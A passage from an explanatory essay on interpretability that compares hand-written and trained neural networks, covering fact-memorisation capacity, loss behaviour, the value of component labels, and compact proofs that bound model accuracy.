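If a network only has to get 90% of its facts right, the number it can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, almost as fast for the designed network as for the trained one. But at any given size, the designed network stores about 9.7 times fewer facts. If every fact has to be right, the gap reaches about 27 times and widens as the networks grow, so the design has some flaw that matters more at larger sizes.

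The organisers also tested a half-trained network, with hand-written input weights and trained output weights. It stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than a fully trained network at either level of accuracy, and this ratio held as the networks grew. It clearly outperformed a network with random input weights and trained output weights, which shows that the hand-written input weights help.

Other constructions have come closer to matching trained networks. In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) constructed a slightly different kind of MLP by choosing some weights at random and solving a system of linear equations for the rest. The challenge organisers found in early tests that an adapted version beat both of their own networks but fell well short of full training. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) reports constructed MLPs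 that come within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained ones when the embeddings point evenly in all directions. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, boristhebrave (2025) found that networks trained to memorise random bits stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with 1.58 for the best construction.

The gap may already have closed. Soon after the challenge opened, an organiser reported that AI agents had found written solutions that seemed to store about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. He had not yet checked these results, so the figures of 9.7 and 3.5 remain the best documented for the challenge.

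A designed network can store more facts without becoming more like a trained one. The organisers can store every possible fact perfectly by using one more hidden neuron than there are input tokens. Each first token activates its own neuron, and the second token sets that neuron's activity to the number of the correct label. They doubt that training would ever find this method. Even in their main construction, the input weights take only three values and inactive neurons identify the label, whereas trained networks have more varied weights and seem to rely on active neurons.

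Training can also miss better weights on this task. The organisers trained many versions of the network, and the version with normalisation but no biases and no connection bypassing the MLP did unusually badly, learning at most 504 facts. A reader of the challenge took the weights of a network trained without normalisation, put them into this version, and got all 672 of that network's facts right. The transfer works because normalisation here multiplies all of a fact's scores by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. The reader suspects that training fell short because some facts leave every neuron inactive, which would make the gradient zero for those facts.

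### Right answers with a high loss

Hand-coded and trained networks can also differ because their makers set different requirements. One researcher hand-coded a network that always chose the best action in a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares. A network later trained by gradient descent on the same problem learned a very different algorithm.

Part of the reason was that the two networks scored actions differently. The researcher only needed the best action to have the highest value, so the values in the hand-written network were often almost equal. During training, larger gaps between the values reduced the loss, even though they didn't change which action scored highest.

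The usual loss for choosing between options shows how this happens. With two actions, the probability of the better one and the loss are

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

loss = −ln(probability)

where the gap is the difference between the two values. A gap of 0.001 gives a loss of 0.693, practically the same as guessing. A gap of 5 gives 0.007. Both networks choose the same action, but gradient descent would keep changing the first one.

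Chiang and Cholak's parity network without layer normalisation is an extreme case. It always gives the right answer, so a designer who checks only the answers would consider it finished. But on long strings its loss, the quantity that training minimises, is almost as high as that of random guessing.

A designer can sometimes fix narrow gaps easily by multiplying the network's final weights by a large number, which widens every gap. For the parity network, the multiplier would have to grow with the square of the string's length, so no fixed multiplier works for all lengths. In the gridworld, narrow gaps only partly explain why the two algorithms differed, and they would presumably have differed even with wider gaps.

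### Using a written network to study a trained one

A hand-built solution helps researchers diagnose training failures. If training fails on parity, the hand-built transformer shows that suitable weights exist, so researchers can look for the cause in the loss or the training procedure.

A hand-written network is weak evidence about the algorithm inside a trained one. The 21 entries on AdderBoard's leaderboard for hand-written networks all add correctly, but they line up digits and handle carries in several ways, so a trained adder may well use a different method from any one of them. Changes to the architecture can also change the method that training finds. Zarechnev reports that making one matrix do three jobs led training to a different way of handling carries, which uses the digits the network has already written.

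Starting from the trained network is more reliable. *Curve Circuits* described trained neurons before writing a copy and comparing the two. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) took the same approach to arithmetic in 46 small trained models, 29 of which were more than 99.99% accurate. It inferred an algorithm from the models' internals, then tested it by replacing internal values, using four worked examples. All 29 accurate models had the same basic circuit, though the attention heads that performed each task differed between models.

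That algorithm works from left to right, unlike the carry method described above. A network that writes the leading digit first must work out the carries before it writes the digits that produce them. If a pair adds up to 9, whether it produces a carry depends on the pairs to its right. The trained models gradually resolve these uncertain carries. Here the order of the digits explains much of the difference, so a fair comparison requires designed and trained networks to use the same format.

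The memorisation challenge's organisers accept that matching a trained network's capacity would not show that they understood the network. They are now using AI agents to look for written solutions whose weights and neuron activity also resemble those of trained networks. This is a stricter test than matching capacity alone, but two networks can be similar in these ways and still compute differently. Interchange interventions on both networks would test more directly whether they compute the same way.

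## Whether specified components make a network understood

People who build networks from specified parts usually hope to understand the result. The post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* describes a common view that current AI systems are hard to understand and control because they consist of huge trained blocks of numbers, and that developers should therefore build them from other components. The reasoning behind this hope has two premises and a conclusion:

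1. People know what each component computes.
2. People know how the components connect.
3. Therefore, people understand how the whole network behaves.

Specifying the weights by hand makes it easy to check what a component computes. In the hand-written XOR network, arithmetic shows that one neuron counts and the other computes AND. Training makes this less certain, since components can drift from their roles or leak extra information. A component's meaning can also depend on the rest of the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a weighted sum that relates vaccination to flu risk. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who read that weight alone as the effect of the vaccine could get the effect's direction wrong.

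A diagram isn't enough to know how a network's components are connected. Every part of a transformer can read the whole residual stream, so a diagram with a few arrows is accurate only if the weights it leaves out are zero or have no effect. A compiler can set those weights to exactly zero, but ordinary training rarely does.

People can fail to understand a network even when they specified and understand all of its components. Suppose a network repeats one rule: halve the number if it is even, otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. People could specify every neuron and every connection. Starting from 26, the network would reach 1 in 10 steps, but from 27 it would take 111 steps and climb as high as 9,232. This behavior isn't obvious from the description of the parts, and the Collatz conjecture, which says that every starting number reaches 1, has remained unproven for decades.

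The network that finds greatest common divisors also repeats a simple step, but it is easy to understand because we know why the repetition works. Each step leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. A list of parts doesn't provide this kind of reason. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar complaint about catalogues of a trained network's features, which they compare to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

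### Choosing the size of the parts

How much people can learn from a specification depends on the size of the parts it describes. "This part computes the AND of its two inputs" can be exactly true, and a network rebuilt from such statements would lose no performance. But someone who had read a million of them still couldn't tell whether the network was, for example, seeking power over people. Descriptions of larger parts, such as "this part plans a route", help answer that kind of question, but they rarely capture everything the part does, so a network rebuilt from them would perform worse. If a part is very large, people may be unable to do what it does, and so couldn't provide examples for training a replacement.

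A more detailed description of a network can be more accurate but harder to learn from. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with one attention head and no MLP layer to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The most detailed description of such a transformer is the list of its 8,320 weights, which is exact, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. The broadest description is "it returns the largest number", which was true of 99.92% of inputs on average.

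An intermediate account divides the network into two parts. One part determines where the attention head attends, and gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. The other copies whatever the head attends to. For the input 12, 10, 9, 3, the 12 gets about 90% of the attention. For 12, 11, 11, 11, it gets only about 53%. The account therefore explains why the network works and suggests which inputs bring it closest to a mistake. An exception is that copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only for the roughly 0.01% of inputs that contain nothing larger.

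Designers can describe a network using components of more than one size. Engineers describe a computer as gates, as adders made of gates, and as instructions that use the adders, and they check each level against the one below. This also works for the network that computes greatest common divisors, where three neurons make one subtraction step and the repeated steps make Euclid's method. The approach works well when someone chose the levels before setting the weights, but a trained network may have no convenient level between its weights and its task.

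### What a label adds

A readable name can make a part seem better understood than it is. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, illustrates this with a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and so make it slippery. The calculations don't use the names. The same diagram could show how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. If random strings replaced the names, the model would give the same results, but few readers could say what it was about.

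Wentworth argues that interpretability is mainly about connecting a model's internals to things in the world. Labeling a node "tree" doesn't show that it represents trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking a neuron that seems to respond to trees. He adds that labels can do harm, because people may think they know what a node means when they have only read its name.

The objection affects some specified components more than others. Tracr's variable `is_x` is 1 exactly when the token is "x", so anyone can check the name against a formula. No formula defines a petal, so only tests on photographs can support calling a component a petal detector. A neuron in the written network that judges sentiment needs both kinds of check. Its word pattern is easy to verify, but whether that pattern signals a negative opinion depends on how people use English.

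Several readers of Wentworth's post thought he had compared the wrong things. One agreed that a neural network can be interpretable if people choose each neuron's meaning in advance and design the weights to match, but pointed out that this isn't deep learning. On this view, learning is what makes networks hard to interpret, and logical models seem clearer because people usually write them by hand. Another reader distinguished optimising each piece for a job that people have defined from optimising the whole system at once. This reader thought that working piece by piece should let people build larger systems before something goes badly wrong, though the systems might perform much worse.

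Another reply was that structure helps even without reliable labels, because it limits the computations a system can carry out and so leaves less to inspect. The response partly accepted this. It granted that discovering that a trained network was doing probabilistic inference over a large set of variables would be great progress, even if nobody knew what the variables meant, and that researchers would know this from the start about a system built that way.

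Readers also disagreed about scale. One thought that any network big enough to be interesting would have too many nodes for programmers to label. Another gave the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator as counterexamples. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand, but people designed them and can read them in pieces. A reviewer of the same post accepted its main point but found the title too strong. The reviewer argued that a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but that neither model would be readable if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion.

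Wentworth's challenge is to remove the labels and work out the meanings again. Goworek and colleagues came close to doing this with Astra's Breakout network. In one version of their decompiling test, they told the language models nothing about the game. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still worked out that the inputs formed a 10×10 grid and wrote programs that matched the network in every board situation. Opus also named the ball, its trail and the paddle. Breakout's fame must have helped with the names, but the result shows that the structure of a written network can reveal much of its meaning without labels.

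Krueger (2022), debating Wentworth in the comments on his own post *Cars and Elephants*, suggested that people might gain confidence in what a system's symbols mean in other ways as well as by recovering the meanings afterwards. They might run experiments, or develop a principled understanding of how to train systems so that their symbols mean what people intend.

### Following the whole or explaining each part

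Lipton distinguishes two properties that people often combine under the word "interpretable". A model is simulatable if a person can take it in all at once, which he suggests means working through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Specifying every component makes a network decomposable, but the network may still be far too large to simulate.

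Lipton also notes that a model's size can differ greatly from the amount of work needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each prediction follows only one path. Similarly, few people could keep the written sentiment network's 1,515 word patterns in mind, but a short review would presumably match only a handful. In contrast, the network for greatest common divisors has a repeating block of only three neurons, but running it 1,000 times means calculating 3,000 neuron outputs, which would take a person more than four hours at five seconds each.

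Lipton concludes that long lists of rules and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. How long a person can reasonably take to step through a model's calculations is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human thought mean that estimates should differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Nobody could step through a network with a billion components in that time, however well each one was specified.

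Philosophers disagree about whether this size matters. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher surveyed four influential accounts of explanation and argued that, on all four, being complex doesn't make an explanation less of an explanation, so neural networks are explainable. Prasetya (2022) objects in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* that they left out another influential account, on which explanations work by unifying. That account fits the earlier examples better, since separate specifications for a million components would unify very little.

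### Predicting, rebuilding and decompiling

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it does on new inputs. This is the simplest test, but it covers only the inputs people try. If a description makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen inputs, a standard estimate is that it could still be wrong on a share of up to about

3 / n

of all inputs like them. Mehta and colleagues tested each algorithmic network on 2,000 new examples, so a perfect score is compatible with errors on about 0.15% of inputs. They warn that inputs chosen to cause trouble might still defeat these networks. The estimate also says nothing about kinds of input that the test left out.

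Correct predictions may not settle which explanation is right, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two teams gave apparently valid explanations of the same model, although the mechanisms they described contradicted each other. One of their criteria for choosing between explanations is

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small change to it would raise the score. This counts against an explanation that people keep patching with exceptions. It wouldn't help anyone choose between the counting and "OR, unless AND" explanations of the hand-written XOR network, which are both exact and about equally short.

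Rebuilding a network from a short description is a stricter test, because it shows whether the description contains enough to reproduce the network's performance. But a builder who already knows how to do the task may fill gaps in the description, and the description can omit rare behavior. If a network misbehaved on one input in a million, a rebuilt version without that fault would score just as well, so the incomplete description would pass.

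Translating a network into code could reveal such a fault, provided the code matches the network on every input. The code also has to be short or well organised enough to read, since anyone can produce an exact translation by writing out all the network's multiplications.

A program may also be equivalent to a network only on some inputs. Goworek and colleagues found that the large weights in Astra's Breakout network always switch its decision neurons fully on or off, so the decompiled programs matched it even on boards that could never occur in a game. Opus 5.5's network uses weights of 3 and −3 for its decision neurons, and simple rules describe it exactly only on boards that can occur in a game. A program that describes exactly how that network plays can therefore still be wrong about what the network would do with a corrupted input.

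### Proving a bound from the weights

Gross and colleagues developed a test that covers every input in a defined set. They first prove that a certain calculation on a network's weights never gives a number higher than the network's true accuracy. Running it on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

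Trying every input would give the exact accuracy and require no understanding. A shorter proof has to skip most inputs, so it needs some knowledge of how the network works. Wherever that knowledge runs out, the proof must assume the worst. They compared 102 ways of doing this on 151 transformers that had learned to find the largest of four numbers:

| What the proof relies on | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
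|---|---|---|
| Trying all 16.8 million inputs | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separating attention, copying and the direct path from input to output | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also grouping together much smaller numbers, which get little attention | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof that guarantees 95.3% replaces each input with simpler ones containing at most three different numbers. For the input 12, 10, 9, 3, it checks sequences such as 12, 10, 10, 3 and 12, 9, 9, 3. Attention blends the values it collects, and Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original.

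The guarantee also depends measurably on how faithful the explanation is. One simplification assumes that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs that used it, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the assumption more closely, even when the proofs were equally long, though the pattern was far from perfect.

These experiments also show how nearly correct descriptions of parts can fail to describe the whole. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could simplify each matrix with only a small error, but they couldn't rule out that the errors would reinforce one another. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. If ten parts in a row could each triple an error, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to 59.

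All these transformers were trained. A written network can be much easier to reason about because its designer chose a method with a known justification. To find the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers up to 999, the repeating block replaces A and B with |A − B| and min(A, B). While the numbers differ and neither is zero, each step lowers the larger one by at least 1, so they become equal within 998 steps. One more step produces a zero and another puts it in second place, so 1,000 repetitions are always enough. This argument covers all of the roughly one million possible pairs, but someone must still check that the weights carry out the block exactly.

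A proof covers only the property that people choose to state. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the network could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the possible inputs, and the guarantee would be the same if those were the inputs that matter most. Nobody has a formula for "contains a cat", so a comparable proof about photographs would need a substitute, such as a fixed set of labelled images. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, but note that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

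### Networks designed and checked by AI

In the experiments on written networks, language models often both wrote and read the networks. In Mehta and colleagues' work, Opus 5.5 wrote, audited, described and rebuilt networks. If no person followed these steps, it is debatable whether the networks count as understood by people.

One reason to think specified components make a network understood is that anyone can examine the design. Goworek and colleagues conclude that a network written this way "is not a black box", and the explanation of Astra's Breakout player is short enough to learn in a few minutes. Mehta and colleagues also inspected their networks by hand. People already rely on bridges and software that no single person understands completely, because someone can examine any part when necessary.

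The argument against calling such a network understood is that understanding requires a person, so a readable file isn't understood until someone reads and follows it. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* raises a similar problem for networks that contain an explanation of something in the world. People who can't commit themselves to that explanation or use it fail to meet some of the conditions for understanding, although they may meet them in a weaker sense. Agreement between AI systems is also limited evidence. Two sessions of the same model may miss the same problems, so the second could approve a misleading description that the first wrote. A model's design notes also may not record how it reached the design, since Astra's reasoning is hidden from users.

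Both sides could accept that these networks are understandable, and that whether anyone understands them depends on the reader. Researchers could test a reader's understanding fairly easily by providing the 200-word descriptions, without any help from AI, and asking the reader to predict the network's answers on unusual inputs and the effect of removing a particular neuron. People would probably do well on the small algorithmic networks. The 865-line program that predicts responses in the visual cortex would be harder, since a person might be able to explain any line of it and still be unable to predict its output for a new picture.
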